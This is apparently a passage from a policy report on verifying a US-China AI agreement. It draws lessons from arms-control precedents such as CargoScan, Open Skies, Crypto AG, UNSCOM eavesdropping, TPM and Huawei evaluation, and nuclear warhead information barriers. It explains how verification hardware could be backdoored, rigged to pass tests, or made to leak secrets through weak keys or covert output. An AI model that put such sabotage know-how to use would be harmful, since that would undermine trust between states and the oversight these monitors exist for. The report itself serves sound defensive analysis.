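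On 9 March the Soviets said the railcar would leave without a scan. The American commander protested and used another treaty right to have the canister opened. The inspectors shone torches inside and saw a missile with three stages, like the SS-25, rather than two, like the SS-20. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk.

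The experts spent five days reviewing the equipment and procedures, according to the history at the Federation of American Scientists. They agreed on technical and operational changes that answered the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the existing agreement. The inspectors were scanning missiles by the end of the month.

The Soviets had thus accepted the machine in principle well before they were willing to let anyone switch it on. The treaty survived the dispute partly because the inspectors had another way to check compliance. An AI agreement that relied on a single device would be at greater risk if the host found a problem with the device, because the inspector would have to either go without evidence or accuse the host of cheating.

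The two countries had also agreed on a more general rule for equipment that inspectors brought through the airport. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* let the host keep out any item that "can perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". The inspectors could explain why they needed the item, but if they did not persuade the host, they had to leave it behind, and both sides reported their views to their governments.

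Monitoring at Votkinsk long outlasted the argument over the X-rays. It ran for 13 years under the INF Treaty and continued under START, a treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Americans left in 2009, when START expired. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after a dispute about a different Russian missile.

### Certifying aircraft under Open Skies

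The Open Skies Treaty, opened for signature in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It eventually had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. A host country had reason to worry that a foreign aircraft might have better cameras than the treaty allowed, or carry equipment for intercepting communications.

The treaty limited optical cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. It also allowed only types of sensor that every member could buy. Before a country used a new type of aircraft, specialists from other members could examine it on the ground and check the sensors in flight over targets of known size. These tests established how low the aircraft could fly without taking sharper pictures than the treaty permitted.

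The host could inspect the aircraft again before each mission, send its own people on the flight and get a copy of the images. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft. In that case, the inspectors had to rely on the host's cameras, much as Chinese inspectors in Virginia would have to rely on American chips. But they could take part in certifying the aircraft beforehand, and they could compare the pictures with targets of known size.

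In September 2018, specialists from more than 20 countries examined a Russian Tu-214 with new digital sensors. The American delegation at first refused to approve the aircraft, and Russian officials complained that the Americans had given no technical explanation. The United States approved it about a week later. American military and intelligence officials had worried for years that digital cameras would help Russia collect better pictures of the United States. Even when a joint examination establishes what a camera does, a government can still hesitate for other reasons.

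The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. The United States complained mainly that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. The procedure for certifying aircraft and sensors still worked, but it offered no way to resolve a dispute about where the aircraft could fly.

### American nuclear equipment in China

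China took no part in these three agreements, so its own experience with American instruments is in one way more relevant, although it did not involve verifying a treaty. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began technical exchanges with Chinese institutes, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to guard and track nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this at a civilian institute near Beijing.

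The exchange ended because Americans feared espionage, not because of any fault in the equipment the laboratories had demonstrated. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American nuclear warhead designs. China denied this, and a group of Stanford scholars criticised the report's evidence, but the laboratories could not continue the exchange.

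Cooperation resumed in the following decade, mainly through civilian agencies. The US Department of Energy supplied detectors that check shipping containers for radioactive material at Yangshan port in Shanghai, where they began operating in 2011. It also helped China set up a training centre for customs officers at Qinhuangdao. In March 2016 the two countries opened a larger centre for nuclear security training in Beijing. China built the buildings and the United States supplied equipment.

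These projects suggest that Beijing does not refuse every American instrument on principle. But they were much less demanding than an inspection. Chinese staff ran the equipment for a purpose both countries shared, and Washington did not use the detectors to check whether China was keeping a promise. A hidden function in a port detector might have revealed something about cargo, which is far less sensitive than an AI model in training. Relations were also better then. By the H20 dispute of 2025, Chinese officials had become much more suspicious, or at least much more willing to say so.

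### What carries over to AI chips

The cases have several conditions in common, though only the nuclear test protocol used random selection:

| Condition | Nuclear tests | CargoScan | Open Skies | Detectors in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Same rights at both test sites | Soviet inspectors in Utah | Members could fly over one another | None |
| Advance inspection | Every component | Documents, equipment and procedures | Aircraft and sensors | China had the equipment |
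| Random choice | Two sets, with some parts mixed | No | No | No |
| Limited output | Only signals needed to measure yield | Images under agreed procedures | Limits on resolution | Radiation readings |
| Host presence | Throughout | Joint procedures | Host's staff on board | Chinese operators |

Reciprocity could carry over easily to AI verification if each country brought its own devices to the other's data centres. Negotiators could then concentrate on reassuring the hosts, as they did for the nuclear tests. Nvidia's chips would not fit this pattern, because in a Virginia data centre the host's own industry would have made the instrument. A partial answer, modelled on Open Skies, would be for Chinese inspectors to help certify the chips and then run workloads of known size to check the chips' reports. But a chip is easier than a camera to rig so that it gives accurate results during a test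 and false ones later.

Advance inspection is a bigger problem. The Soviets had 45 days to examine cables, recorders and the computers of the time, with electrical diagrams of the equipment. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and giving China diagrams of the whole chip would also reveal much of the technology that American export controls are meant to protect. A simple external device, such as a network tap, would be a better candidate because its builder could disclose everything about it without revealing the design of an advanced chip.

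The INF Treaty's rule against unrelated functions also favors single-purpose devices. An AI chip would fail that rule because it can run almost any program. A small recorder that could do only one job might pass.

**Random choice** should work better for chips than it did for CORRTEX, because there are so many of them. Suppose that a builder has doctored 1% of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, and the host examines 300 at random. The chance that at least one of the 300 is a doctored chip is

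1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the examination destroyed the 300 sampled chips, at about $30,000 each, it would cost $9 million, or 3% of the value of all the chips. If the builder had tampered with only one chip, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it. If the builder had put the same flaw in every chip, any chip the host examined would contain it, but the host might not recognise the flaw.

Random selection also can't reveal whether the manufacturer kept copies of the chips' signing keys. One remedy is to create new keys after the selection while both sides watch, but both would then have to trust the machine that created them.

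A firmware update can also make a chip different from the sample that the host examined. Under the 1990 protocol, the inspectors had to announce any change to the equipment's layout at least two days before the final rehearsal, and the host then had one day to reject it. Nobody could properly examine new chip firmware in a day. The parties could freeze the software and repeat the whole inspection whenever they had to change it, although running old firmware carries risks.

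**Limited output** may be the most useful condition to copy. CORRTEX recorded an explosion for a few thousandths of a second, while an AI monitor would operate for months or years beside valuable secrets, so even a tiny leak could matter. A device that leaked one bit a second would take about 250,000 years to leak a one-terabyte model, but less than five minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key that might give access to the model.

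The host could prevent a live leak by keeping the device off any outside network. It could let the device write a short report to a disc, make two copies and choose one, as in 1990. Someone could still hide information in the report. A delay of a few days would usually be acceptable for a long training run. Location verification would not work well under this arrangement because it needs a live connection. Attestation could work with occasional reports, and a recorder attached to a network tap could work without any outside connection. American and Russian laboratories later limited output further in their prototypes for checking nuclear warheads.

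Host presence would be fairly easy to arrange, since the host runs the data centre anyway. A rival's staff can also live beside a sensitive factory for years, as they did at Votkinsk. The nuclear test protocol also protected the host by letting it go ahead with an explosion even if the inspector's equipment had broken down. An AI agreement could likewise let a data centre keep running when a monitor failed, while inspectors used another method to find out what had happened. The rival could not then use the monitor to shut down the data centre, but the agreement would need to limit how long the host could go on without it.

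## Cases in which foreign equipment was refused or found compromised

The Soviet Union and China never bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that supplied more than 120 countries. They suspected that the company had ties to the West, and the CIA did secretly own it. Most suspicions about foreign equipment are never confirmed or disproved this clearly.

### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, according to a Washington Post investigation carried in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The company made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest.

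The American National Security Agency (NSA) designed the weakened machines' electronics to produce a stream of characters that looked random and endless but repeated itself soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines had no hidden switch or transmitter. The owners later agreed that any weakness had to escape the usual statistical tests and look like a mistake if someone found it.

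Simple tests of the output would not have helped. Suppose a buyer believes that a machine can use any of 2¹²⁸ keys, when it uses only 2⁴⁰. Every message would still look scrambled, but a computer that tries a billion keys a second could try all 2⁴⁰ in about 18 minutes. Trying all 2¹²⁸ would take far longer than the age of the universe. A builder could rig the key generator in an AI chip in the same way, then work out the key and use it to sign false reports.

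Several of the company's engineers noticed something was wrong. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed the machines in Syria without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Two other engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of scrambled text with the original.

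After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina became convinced that the cipher machines it had bought from Crypto AG had helped the British. The company sent its scientific adviser, Kjell-Ove Widman, who was secretly working for the intelligence services. Widman blamed an old speech scrambler and told the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company. In the H20 dispute, China's internet regulator also began by asking the manufacturer for an explanation, but such an explanation is weak evidence if a dishonest company would give the same one.

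Switzerland investigated Crypto AG twice without establishing whether its machines had been tampered with, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American agencies owned it and ordered weaknesses in its machines. The army's signals office wanted to examine a machine the company had sold abroad but could not get one until 1982. A year later its experts could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuits did not match the user documentation, which was suspicious but could have been an error.

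The police investigated again in 1994, after Iran had jailed a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people, only two of whom could describe any tampering. They could not establish who owned the company, because they could trace its ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993, but it kept this from the police and began learning to read the weakened machines' messages itself.

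The CIA's own history of the operation estimated that as many as five or six countries might have been reading the messages. This suggests that a backdoor can serve states other than the one that built it.

Proof became public only in February 2020, after journalists obtained this 96-page CIA history and a German account. By then the CIA had already sold off the company's assets. The Swiss committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although it found errors in the details about Switzerland.

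At least half a dozen countries had already cancelled or suspended their contracts in the 1990s, when the Bühler affair reached the press. Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost immediately.

Switzerland protected itself better. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a parliamentary oversight committee, concluded that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the machines and influence their design because the company developed them in Switzerland. Another firm, whose customers included the Swiss intelligence services, did sell the government insecure devices. The committee recommended that the state keep its own experts and buy from Swiss-owned suppliers. A verification device shared by rival states will be foreign to at least one of them, so they cannot all buy from domestic suppliers, but they can all train their own experts.

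### The UN monitoring system in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out most of the inspections. In 1995 UNSCOM installed a remote monitoring system with 30 cameras at seven sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000).

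In early 1999 the American press reported two eavesdropping operations connected with the weapons inspections in Iraq. UNSCOM, the UN body running the inspections, had asked for one of them. The security services that hid Iraq's weapons material also protected Saddam Hussein. TIME reported that inspectors at first used Israeli scanners, carried in backpacks, to listen to those services' radios and phones. In March 1998 American agents posing as UNSCOM staff planted automatic devices, hidden in ordinary-looking objects, that sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the NSA.

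Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. But the United States gave UNSCOM only material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details useful for choosing bombing targets, though they said the help was modest. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998.

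The other operation involved the cameras. In 1996 UNSCOM added equipment that relayed their pictures to its headquarters in Baghdad. On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed and ran the relays had hidden antennas in them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that this eavesdropping had nothing to do with looking for forbidden weapons, and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. The Post also reported that at least two other technicians whom Washington had lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

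The evidence about the relays is weaker than that about Crypto AG. The Post relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the White House would not discuss the claim that UNSCOM had not been informed. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, told Scoblic in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (1999) that people had "credibly argued" that an extra circuit might have been added to the equipment, but that he could not know what anyone had done behind his back. UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in a 2001 interview for a United Nations oral history that the Americans had never dismissed the reports as nonsense, but he did not know how much of them was true.

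Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying since 1991. It was right that the United States was collecting more information than the inspections needed, and probably right about the relays too.

Iraq was also cheating. In 1995 a senior defector had described its elaborate system for hiding weapons, and the inspectors had turned to eavesdropping because of such deception. Both sides could also be at fault under an AI agreement. If a bugged American monitor revealed a hidden cluster of chips in Guizhou, both governments would have a valid complaint, and each would probably talk only about the other's offence.

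Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, but the reports helped end UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced in December 1999. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, describes the rules for the new body, which would recruit its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Governments could still give it intelligence but could expect none in return.

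These rules covered people and information, and they left Iraq with no way to check the equipment. In 2002 the Security Council also gave the inspectors the right to bring in equipment freely, without Iraq searching their baggage. That may have been sensible with a country that had hidden weapons for years, and Iraq had little choice after losing a war. China would not accept an inspection on those terms. The American and Soviet governments, which negotiated as equals, had let each other take equipment apart first.

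UNSCOM also shows the limits of a neutral operator. It worked for the Security Council, and its chairman was an Australian diplomat, but it depended on member states for technicians and equipment. Its leaders therefore could not vouch for what the equipment contained.

### The cameras at Karaj

Iran had good reasons to be wary of foreign equipment. In the 1980s American spies could read 80 to 90% of the messages it sent on Crypto AG machines. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their German-made controllers. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

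On 23 June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel, removed the four surveillance cameras that the IAEA's nuclear inspectors kept there, and would not let the agency replace them. In October Iran told the agency that it was investigating whether "the terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. The agency rejected the idea and offered to let Iran inspect the cameras with agency officials present.

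Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on 15 December. Under its terms (IAEA, 2021), the agency would provide a sample camera and technical information on 19 December for Iranian security and judiciary officials to analyse while inspectors watched. It would install the new cameras before the end of the month. Iran said on 19 December that its technical inspections had begun (Israel Hayom, *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site*, 2021). The cameras were installed on schedule, according to Masterson (2022) in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

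*UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2021) reported that Iran had offered no evidence for its suspicion. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera*, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, showed journalists one of the cameras and said that it was not connected to any network and that tampering would leave traces. The agency did not have the recent recordings because Iran had been withholding them since February. Saboteurs could have watched the workshop through these cameras only if somebody had added a transmitter or obtained the recordings inside Iran.

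Grossi went further and said that nobody could tamper with the cameras, but nobody can prove that about any device. Iran's examination of a sample camera could not prove it either, because the agency supplied the sample and Iran's accusation was about the cameras that had been at Karaj in June. Iran does not seem to have published what its experts found.

The agency was suspicious too, because when Iran let it see the old cameras in September, the data storage unit was missing from one of them. Iran said the attack had destroyed the recordings, but Grossi found the disappearance "very strange".

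Meanwhile, the workshop had restarted in August with no cameras. By mid-November it had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Masterson cites. Iran agreed to the new cameras after the United States threatened to call a special meeting of the agency's board. Iran therefore had something to gain from making the accusation, whether or not it believed the claim. A host in an AI agreement could stall in the same way unless the agreement set a deadline for examining a suspect device.

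The new cameras stayed at Karaj for only about a month. In January 2022 Iran moved the work to Isfahan, and the agency sealed the machines at Karaj and took its cameras away. That June the agency's board criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran retaliated by removing 27 of the agency's cameras around the country, and examining more cameras would not have prevented this.

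### The Trusted Platform Module

China's dispute over the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the closest precedent for attestation on AI chips. The TPM is a security chip, now included in most new PCs, that lets a remote party check which software a computer loaded when it started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body whose founders included Intel, Microsoft and IBM, wrote its specification.

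The TPM keeps its record in registers, as follows:

1. When the computer is switched on, its first piece of firmware computes a digest of the next program and sends it to the TPM before running that program.
2. The TPM combines the digest with the value already in the register.
3. Each program does the same for the next one.
4. When somebody asks for a report, the TPM signs the register's value together with a fresh random number.

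The second step uses the formula

new value = *H*(old value ‖ digest)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. A malicious program therefore can't erase the evidence that it was loaded, because the only way to clear the register is to restart the computer, and then the process begins again. If anyone changes a program, or the order in which programs load, the final value will be different.

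The TPM will record and sign a false digest if the first piece of firmware sends one, because it does not monitor the computer directly. The person reading the report also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the chip's key, as with the AI chips described earlier.

China at first kept out the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), because rules from 1999 restricted the sale of foreign encryption products and the TPM of the time used foreign algorithms. PC makers generally left the chip out of computers for the Chinese market or disabled it. In December 2007 China's cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). It does much the same job with the Chinese algorithms SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

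Nobody has publicly shown that the TPM contains a backdoor, and documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden are slight evidence against one. They showed that a CIA team had worked on extracting a TPM's secrets by measuring its power use. The CIA would have had less need for this if it already had a secret way in, though the team might not have known about one.

In 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found that chips from Infineon, a German company that makes TPMs, had been generating weak keys for years. They could recognise the affected keys by a pattern in the public half, without opening a chip. Cracking a key of one common type would cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing time, when it should have been practically impossible. The chips had passed official security certification. The flaw was probably accidental, but Crypto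 AG's owners had also wanted their deliberate weaknesses to look accidental.

China could also point to a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted and which became part of an American standard in 2006. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. The American standards agency withdrew its support after the Snowden leaks. The TPM did not require this generator, but the case made it harder to dismiss suspicion of American-led cryptographic standards as mere protectionism. (Protectionism may well have played a part, since the TCM also gave Chinese chipmakers a market.)

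Some of America's allies were uneasy as well. In 2013 Germany's information security agency said that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure could lose some control over their computers by using Windows 8 with the new version of the TPM.

The new version, TPM 2.0, allowed China to return to the shared standard. The old specification had fixed the main algorithms, but TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers choose from a list that includes the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. China moved from its separate design to the shared standard in about eight years. It supported TPM 2.0 when the international standards bodies adopted it in 2015, and the Chinese company Nationz now makes TPM 2.0 chips.

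The shared standard is encouraging for jointly designed systems, but it solved only the host's problem. A Chinese ministry can now buy a Chinese chip that uses Chinese algorithms and follows the same specification as everybody else's, and it can be fairly confident that the chip is safe to have in the building. In arms control terms, the standard provides some certification. It provides hardly any authentication, because Chinese inspectors in Virginia would still depend on the manufacturer that certified the key, even if the chip signed its reports with SM2.

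### Huawei equipment in Britain

Britain has had similar doubts about Chinese equipment, and studied it for longer than China is known to have studied any American chip. BT, the country's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed British security clearance. From 2014 an oversight board led by British intelligence officials published an annual report on the centre.

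Huawei gave the centre its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A compiler turns this into the binary code that a machine runs. Harmless source code therefore proves nothing about a router unless the router's binary code was compiled from it. To check this, the evaluators have to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary code installed on the router.

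Compiling the same source code twice can produce different files even without tampering, for instance because the compiler adds the date or the engineers used different versions of their tools. An evaluator who compares the files and finds a thousand differences can't easily tell whether one of them is a backdoor. The manufacturer first has to make compilation exactly repeatable, which Huawei had not done.

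The oversight board became more worried as the work went on:

- Its first reports, from 2015, concluded that the centre was doing enough to reduce the risks to national security.
- In 2018 the board could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had examined matched the software in British networks.
- In 2019 it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before, and serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One mobile base station product had contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions.
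- In 2020 it reported that the centre had matched source and binary code for some products, but Huawei had yet to make this routine. The centre had also found a flaw serious enough to be of "national significance". The board knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The centre never announced finding a deliberate backdoor, and British officials said in 2019 that they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Ten years of access therefore did not confirm the suspicion, but it did not clear Huawei either, because careless code gives any attacker a way in and makes a deliberate flaw easier to pass off as an accident. According to other documents from Snowden, the NSA had broken into Huawei's network, partly to learn how to spy on customers who used the company's equipment.

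In January 2020 Britain decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the Centre could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

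The government was also under pressure from Washington and from its own members of parliament, so the technical argument may not have been decisive. It was still reasonable, because the evaluation had depended on the product staying fairly stable, which export controls prevented. The same controls could disrupt a joint inspection of AI equipment if they forced a Chinese builder to keep changing its chips.

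In 2018, without waiting for an evaluation, Australia excluded 5G suppliers that might have to follow a foreign government's orders. The rule was plainly aimed at Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. Laboratory testing could not have resolved the objection, because it was about Chinese law. China could make the same objection about US law to a chip from California, even if the chip had not been compromised.

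Huawei was trying to sell millions of lines of existing code, much of it old. A verification device could avoid some of these problems if its builders kept the program small and made compilation repeatable from the beginning. Chinese and American engineers could then each compile the agreed source code and check that they got the same file. They would still need to confirm that the device was running that file and that its chip was working as it should.

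### Compromises that nobody exposed

A list of known cases leaves out every backdoor that worked and stayed secret. According to the investigation in the Daily Herald, the CIA used money from Crypto AG to buy a second encryption company and support a third. The documents do not give the names of these two companies, whose customers may never have learned of the CIA's involvement.

Victims also have a reason to keep quiet. The governments that had bought the weakened machines said very little after the revelations of 2020, and Swissinfo suggested that any comment would have been an admission of negligence. Evidence has also been lost. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that the Swiss intelligence service had broken the rules by destroying records of its dealings with foreign partners as late as 2014.

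A device's clean record is therefore weak evidence that the device is clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of foreign security devices contain a backdoor and that the public ever learns about one backdoor in five. Out of 100 devices, ten have a backdoor and two of those become known. Of the 98 with a clean record, eight are still compromised, so the chance that any one of them has a backdoor is

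8 / 98 ≈ 8%

which is barely lower than the 10% at the start.

The record is also skewed in the other direction. A list of famous cases could make foreign devices look more dangerous than they are, because accusations make news and equipment that works for 20 years without a scandal does not.

These cases do not show that American equipment is worse than Chinese equipment, because the United States has had large leaks and a press that can publish them, and nobody has obtained a comparable internal history from Chinese intelligence. The best-known allegation against China concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In 2018 Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. The African Union had replaced the servers before the report appeared.

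Outside inspection exposed few of the deliberate compromises described here. Insiders and internal documents revealed Crypto AG's secret, and the reports about Iraq came from officials. Crypto AG's engineers had noticed the weak algorithms decades before the public did, but the company fired one of them and blocked others from fixing the flaws. An AI agreement could make building a backdoor riskier by protecting engineers who report one and giving them somewhere to report it outside their own company and government.

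## Jointly built prototypes for checking nuclear warheads

Since the 1990s, weapons scientists have tried having the host and the inspector jointly design equipment for checking nuclear warheads, whereas the governments that bought Crypto AG's weakened machines had no part in designing them. Checking a warhead resembles checking an AI data centre more closely than measuring a nuclear test does, because the inspector has to learn one fact about an object whose other details the host must keep secret.

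### Turning a secret measurement into a light

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons. A detector that sorts the gamma rays by energy can show which isotopes (forms of the element) are in a sealed container. Adding a neutron count reveals roughly how much plutonium is there, and the readings also contain clues about its shape. No nuclear power would let a rival study such readings from a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, so they can't show the readings to those states' inspectors either.

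An information barrier keeps the readings out of the inspector's sight. In the design that *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) describes, the detectors and the comparison with agreed thresholds are inside the barrier, and the operator can reach only the display, controls and power supply. A check works roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the questions in advance, for example whether a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium.
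2. The host puts the sealed container into a shielded enclosure with the detectors.
3. The detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons.
4. A computer inside the barrier works out the amount of plutonium and compares it with the threshold.
5. A filter, called a data barrier, lets only the yes or no through to the display.
6. The inspector sees a green or a red light.

The questions have to stay fixed. Suppose inspectors knew that a warhead contained between 0 and 8 kilograms of plutonium and could choose a new threshold for each measurement. Every answer would halve the range, so after ten measurements they would know the mass to within

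8 kg / 2¹⁰ ≈ 8 grams

A monitor that answered yes-or-no questions about an AI training run would need the same restriction.

The light protects the host but gives the inspector very little evidence. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. They measured two ordinary plutonium samples with all the data visible, then hid the data and measured a real nuclear weapon component. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on disarmament, says Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s were not convinced by such lights. One of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

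### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched a joint project on this problem in September 1996. Viktor Mikhailov, one of the three officials behind it, was by then Russia's atomic energy minister and had led the Soviet team at the Nevada test eight years earlier. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years* (Nicholas, 2023) describes the project as a way to fulfil promises by Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. The IAEA would monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, even while it was still in secret shapes.

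The negotiators made the job easier by limiting what the inspectors had to establish. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered four levels of ambition and chose the second. Under it, inspectors would accept secret objects without trying to prove that they were warheads or warhead parts. The inspectors would check three attributes: that plutonium was present, that it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as the two countries' weapons plutonium does), and that its mass was above an agreed minimum. To decide how many containers to sample, the experts asked what it would take to detect a country taking back about 1% of the material.

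By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model treaty text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest, and the parties closed the project in 2002. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new governments had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The parties' working group reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the job.

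The working group's verdict was too generous. Shea himself listed authentication as an unresolved issue at a seminar in Vienna, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Nobody had worked out how one party could confirm that the equipment was trustworthy without reducing the others' trust in it. The project ended for political reasons before this problem could stop it.

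### The Russian machine at Sarov

Work continued on one piece, a measuring system called AVNG. The three parties had drawn up its initial design, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built it in the closed city of Sarov with American money, according to *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur, 2019). It was essentially a room shielded against radio signals, with a neutron counter and a gamma detector inside.

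AVNG had an open mode, for plutonium that was not secret, and a secure mode. The open mode showed the full measurements on a monitor, while the secure mode showed only the lights. In open mode, inspectors could check the readings against samples of known composition. But a dishonest builder could design the machine to give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the designers tried to prevent this. They used two computers with a one-way link. The control computer had information about whether the container was secret, but it could not send anything to the measurement computer, which therefore had to treat every container the same way.

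This makes cheating harder but still possible. The builder could rig the control computer, which has access to the mode setting. The measurement computer might also identify the known samples from their radiation, since it measures their composition precisely.

The Russians demonstrated the machine over three days in June 2009. The American observers couldn't enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room and each afternoon watched videos of that morning's work. To check that the videos were genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and gave them unpredictable objects to show, such as an airline baggage tag. They also chose one of the samples for measurement.

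Russian laboratories had made four plutonium samples for the tests, which American experts had checked using the laboratories' data. The agreed thresholds were 2 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.1 between plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. Three of the samples should therefore have produced these lights:

| Sample | Contains plutonium | More than 2 kg | Ratio below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Red | Green |
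| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the machine gave the right answers, including for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut itself down when the operators opened a door in secure mode or cut the power. The paper's list of measurements does not include the fourth sample, which would have been the hardest case because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.1 were exactly on the two thresholds.

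The operators also measured only unclassified samples. The machine recognized these by grooves in their containers, and for one test the operators filled in a groove so that it would treat an unclassified sample as secret. The demonstration showed that AVNG could measure plutonium and hide the details. The Americans still had to trust that a Russian machine in a Russian building, which they had seen only on video, would give genuine results for a real warhead component.

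*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) gives an American participant's view of the cooperation. In the early stages, the experts met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. Luke concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together, though it takes a great deal of work. The project took far too long, partly because of budgets and policymakers, and many of the staff changed during it.

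Luke thought it helped that the problem was so narrow. Both sides assumed from the start that the barrier would cover all three attributes, so the Russians did not have to explain which measurements would be harmful to reveal. If they had needed to discuss that, Luke thinks the Americans would have had to leave the room.

### Who handles the device last

A jointly designed device still has to go from a factory to the host's building, and each side wants to be the last to examine it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way round this:

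1. The two sides design the device together and keep identical copies of the plans.
2. The host examines and certifies several finished devices.
3. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to examine.
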